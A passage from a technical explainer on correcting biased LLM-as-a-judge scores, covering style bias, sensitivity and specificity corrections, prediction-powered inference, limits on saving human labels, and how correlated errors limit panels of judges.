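Here style is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's preference for elaboration. If c falls by 0.5 and the quality of every elaborate answer rises by 0.5, the formula predicts the same verdicts. Therefore, no number of comparisons can show whether elaborate answers win because they are better or because the judge likes elaboration. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, every value of c fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. Position bias, by contrast, can be measured because the judge can be shown the same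 two answers in both orders.

Estimating c anyway requires an assumption about quality, usually that it is unrelated to style. Xu and colleagues designed a test in which that assumption held, and the correction helped five biased judges find the best answers much more often. The correction made results worse on two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar, apparently because quality was related to length in them and the correction removed some real quality from the scores.

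Researchers can test a judge for style bias by showing it the same content in a plain style and an elaborate one. The quality is equal, so any preference must come from style. In one such test, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time. Researchers can also obtain trusted labels for a few answers and check whether correcting for the bias improves the judge's agreement with them.

### Correcting right-or-wrong verdicts

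Human labels can also correct a score directly. The simplest case is a judge that marks each answer right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it marks right, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. The answers it marks right include some of each:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

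observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 marks 80% of a model's answers right, the true rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77. The correction is small because the judge wrongly accepts about 7% of all answers and wrongly rejects about 4%, and these errors partly cancel. For a weaker model that is right 40% of the time, the same judge would mark 56% of answers right. The raw scores therefore put the two models 24 points apart, when the true gap is about 37.

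Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and extend it to rating scales. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. Their confidence intervals account for the limited size of both the calibration set and the test set.

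### When the judge favours one of the models

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the test set. A developer might then measure these rates once and reuse them for every new model, but this is unsafe if the judge is more lenient towards some models.

Suppose a student and its rival are both right 75% of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.70 for the rival and only 0.50 for the student, because wrong answers in a familiar style are more likely to pass. It marks 78.75% of the rival's answers right and 83.75% of the student's. Correcting both scores with the rival's error rates gives 75% for the rival, which is correct, and 82.7% for the student. The correction increases the student's false lead from 5 points to 7.7, because it divides the gap by 0.65. This divisor, sensitivity + specificity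 − 1, is called Youden's J, and the closer it is to zero, the more the correction magnifies such errors.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case with real models. On biology questions with an answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows what Mistral Large's verdicts implied about Gemma's lead.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
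|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction moved the estimate further in the wrong direction, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. Using separate error rates for each model corrected the overconfidence but left an interval too wide to use, because J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Family preference doesn't explain the difference in error rates, since a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also scored Gemma's answers too low and put Qwen ahead, despite being from the Gemma family. Error rates can differ between models for many other reasons.

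Error rates measured on BLIP-2's short answers would therefore be a poor basis for correcting LLaVA's score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a version of the correction that allows the judge's error rates to vary between groups of answers. The same caution applies to contextual calibration.

### Prediction-powered inference

A more flexible method avoids error rates altogether. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores a large set of answers, and people score a random sample of the same kind. The sample shows how far the judge is off on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimator for an average:

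estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose the judge gives a student's answers an average of 8.0. On the sample, people give an average of 7.1 and the judge 7.9. The judge's average there is 0.8 too high, so the corrected estimate is 8.0 minus 0.8, or 7.2. In the example of the reversed ranking, people would find that the judge scored the student half a point too high and the rival accurately, so correcting each score separately would put the rival back in front.

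With n answers in the sample and N in the large set, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of (judge's score − human score) / n + variance of judge's score / N)

The first term usually dominates because people score far fewer answers than the judge does. Its size depends on how much the judge's error varies from answer to answer, not on the average error. A judge that overrated every answer by exactly 0.8 points would therefore be as useful as a perfect one, while a judge that is right on average saves little human work if its errors vary widely.

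The method works even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as the sample and the large set are both chosen at random from the same model's answers to the same kinds of question. The judge must also not have been trained or adjusted on the sample's human scores. The method treats those scores as the truth, so the estimate will share any mistakes the human scorers make.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than the human scores alone. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, therefore use a version with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

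estimate = λ × judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − λ × judge's score) on the sample

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 this is the original method. Choosing λ to minimise the variance means that, with enough data, the judge can't make the estimate worse. In an experiment that estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence in place of a judge, the human labels gave as much precision as about 50% more labels would have given on their own.

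The table compares the methods for the earlier judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, when the true rate is 77%. The figures are for the case where people label 200 random answers and the judge marks an unlimited number.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 points |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.5 points |
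| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.72) | ±4.3 points |

Here the sensitivity and specificity correction gives a slightly less precise estimate than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 for the correction to help.

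They reply to advocates of prediction-powered inference that it becomes biased if the share of right answers differs between the sample and the test, while their correction does not. This is true if the judge's error rates stay the same. That assumption is doubtful when a judge may favour one model, so a fresh random sample of each model's answers is safer. Even this can fail with a very weak judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the weighted version correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

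### How many human labels a judge can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved how much any such method can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most:

savings factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example above, ρ² is 0.47 and the factor is 1.9, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 375 human labels alone. Their main result is that the factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Even unlimited verdicts from such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

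The proof requires several conditions:

- Both the human labels and the judge's verdicts are binary, such as right or wrong.
- People label a random sample of answers.
- The method gives an unbiased estimate and uses no model of which questions are hard for the judge.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right.

To see why such a judge helps so little, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge rejects all of its wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. Half of the judge's rejections are mistakes. It agrees with the truth on 90% of answers, the same share as a judge that accepted every answer, and the savings factor is 1.8.

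In practice the savings were often smaller. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, the savings factor stayed below 2 for all six models. On MMLU it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with these probabilities. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4.

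High agreement with people doesn't solve this problem or rule out a large bias. A judge whose verdicts are correct 85% of the time can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. It can even reverse the ranking. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and every model it grades is right wherever the judge is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks each correct answer there as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

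The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. GPT-4 had the correct answers when it graded MM-Vet, so it could be a better judge than its ability to read images suggests. Halving the number of trusted labels can also save a lot of money, since *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of a trusted label at about 16 times that of a judge's score. But these savings matter mainly for large tests. LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) has only 60 questions, so people could rate all of a model's answers.

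### When a panel of judges helps

Adding more judges is cheaper than adding people. If k judges are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is r, averaging them reduces random error as much as a smaller number of independent judges would:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges provide nine effective votes when r = 0, but when r is positive, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/r, no matter how many judges are added.

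Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions each labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

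Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but they tended to fail on the same pairs. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are also accurate enough. A panel of six leading models and five small open-weight ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

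A panel can still outperform its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but they beat every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family to the panel helped more than adding a new prompt. A panel is also useful when a developer has no labels to show which judge is best.

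The formula for effective votes applies to scattered errors, but whether a panel removes a bias depends on how many members share it. Suppose five judges rate the student and its rival from the first example. If one judge gives the half-point bonus, the student's average total rises from 23 to 23.3, and the rival stays ahead with 24. If four judges give it, the student gets 24.2 and wins. Pomms reduced self-preference by the same kind of averaging. A panel's average can also replace the single judge's score in prediction-powered inference, and a sample of human ratings would then correct any bias the judges share.

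### Reporting a judge's scores

Panels can also make results look more certain than they are if the margin of error treats votes on the same question as independent. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs and had ten judges vote on each pair. When they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, the difference between the two sides was statistically significant in 79% of the sets. When they counted each pair once, it was significant in 52%.

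Fiedler's checklist for reports based on right-or-wrong verdicts asks for:

- whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by what method
- the number of human labels, and whether they cover each model separately
- confidence intervals, with the sources of uncertainty they include
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, and how much J differs between the models

If J is low or differs a lot between models, the advice is to weaken the claim rather than look for the correction that gives the most favourable result. The comparison can still be wrong when J is acceptable and similar for both models. On mathematics questions, J was moderate for both Gemma and Qwen, and the difference in J was within the margin of error. The two models were only 0.3 points apart, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Qwen ahead by 4.6 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.
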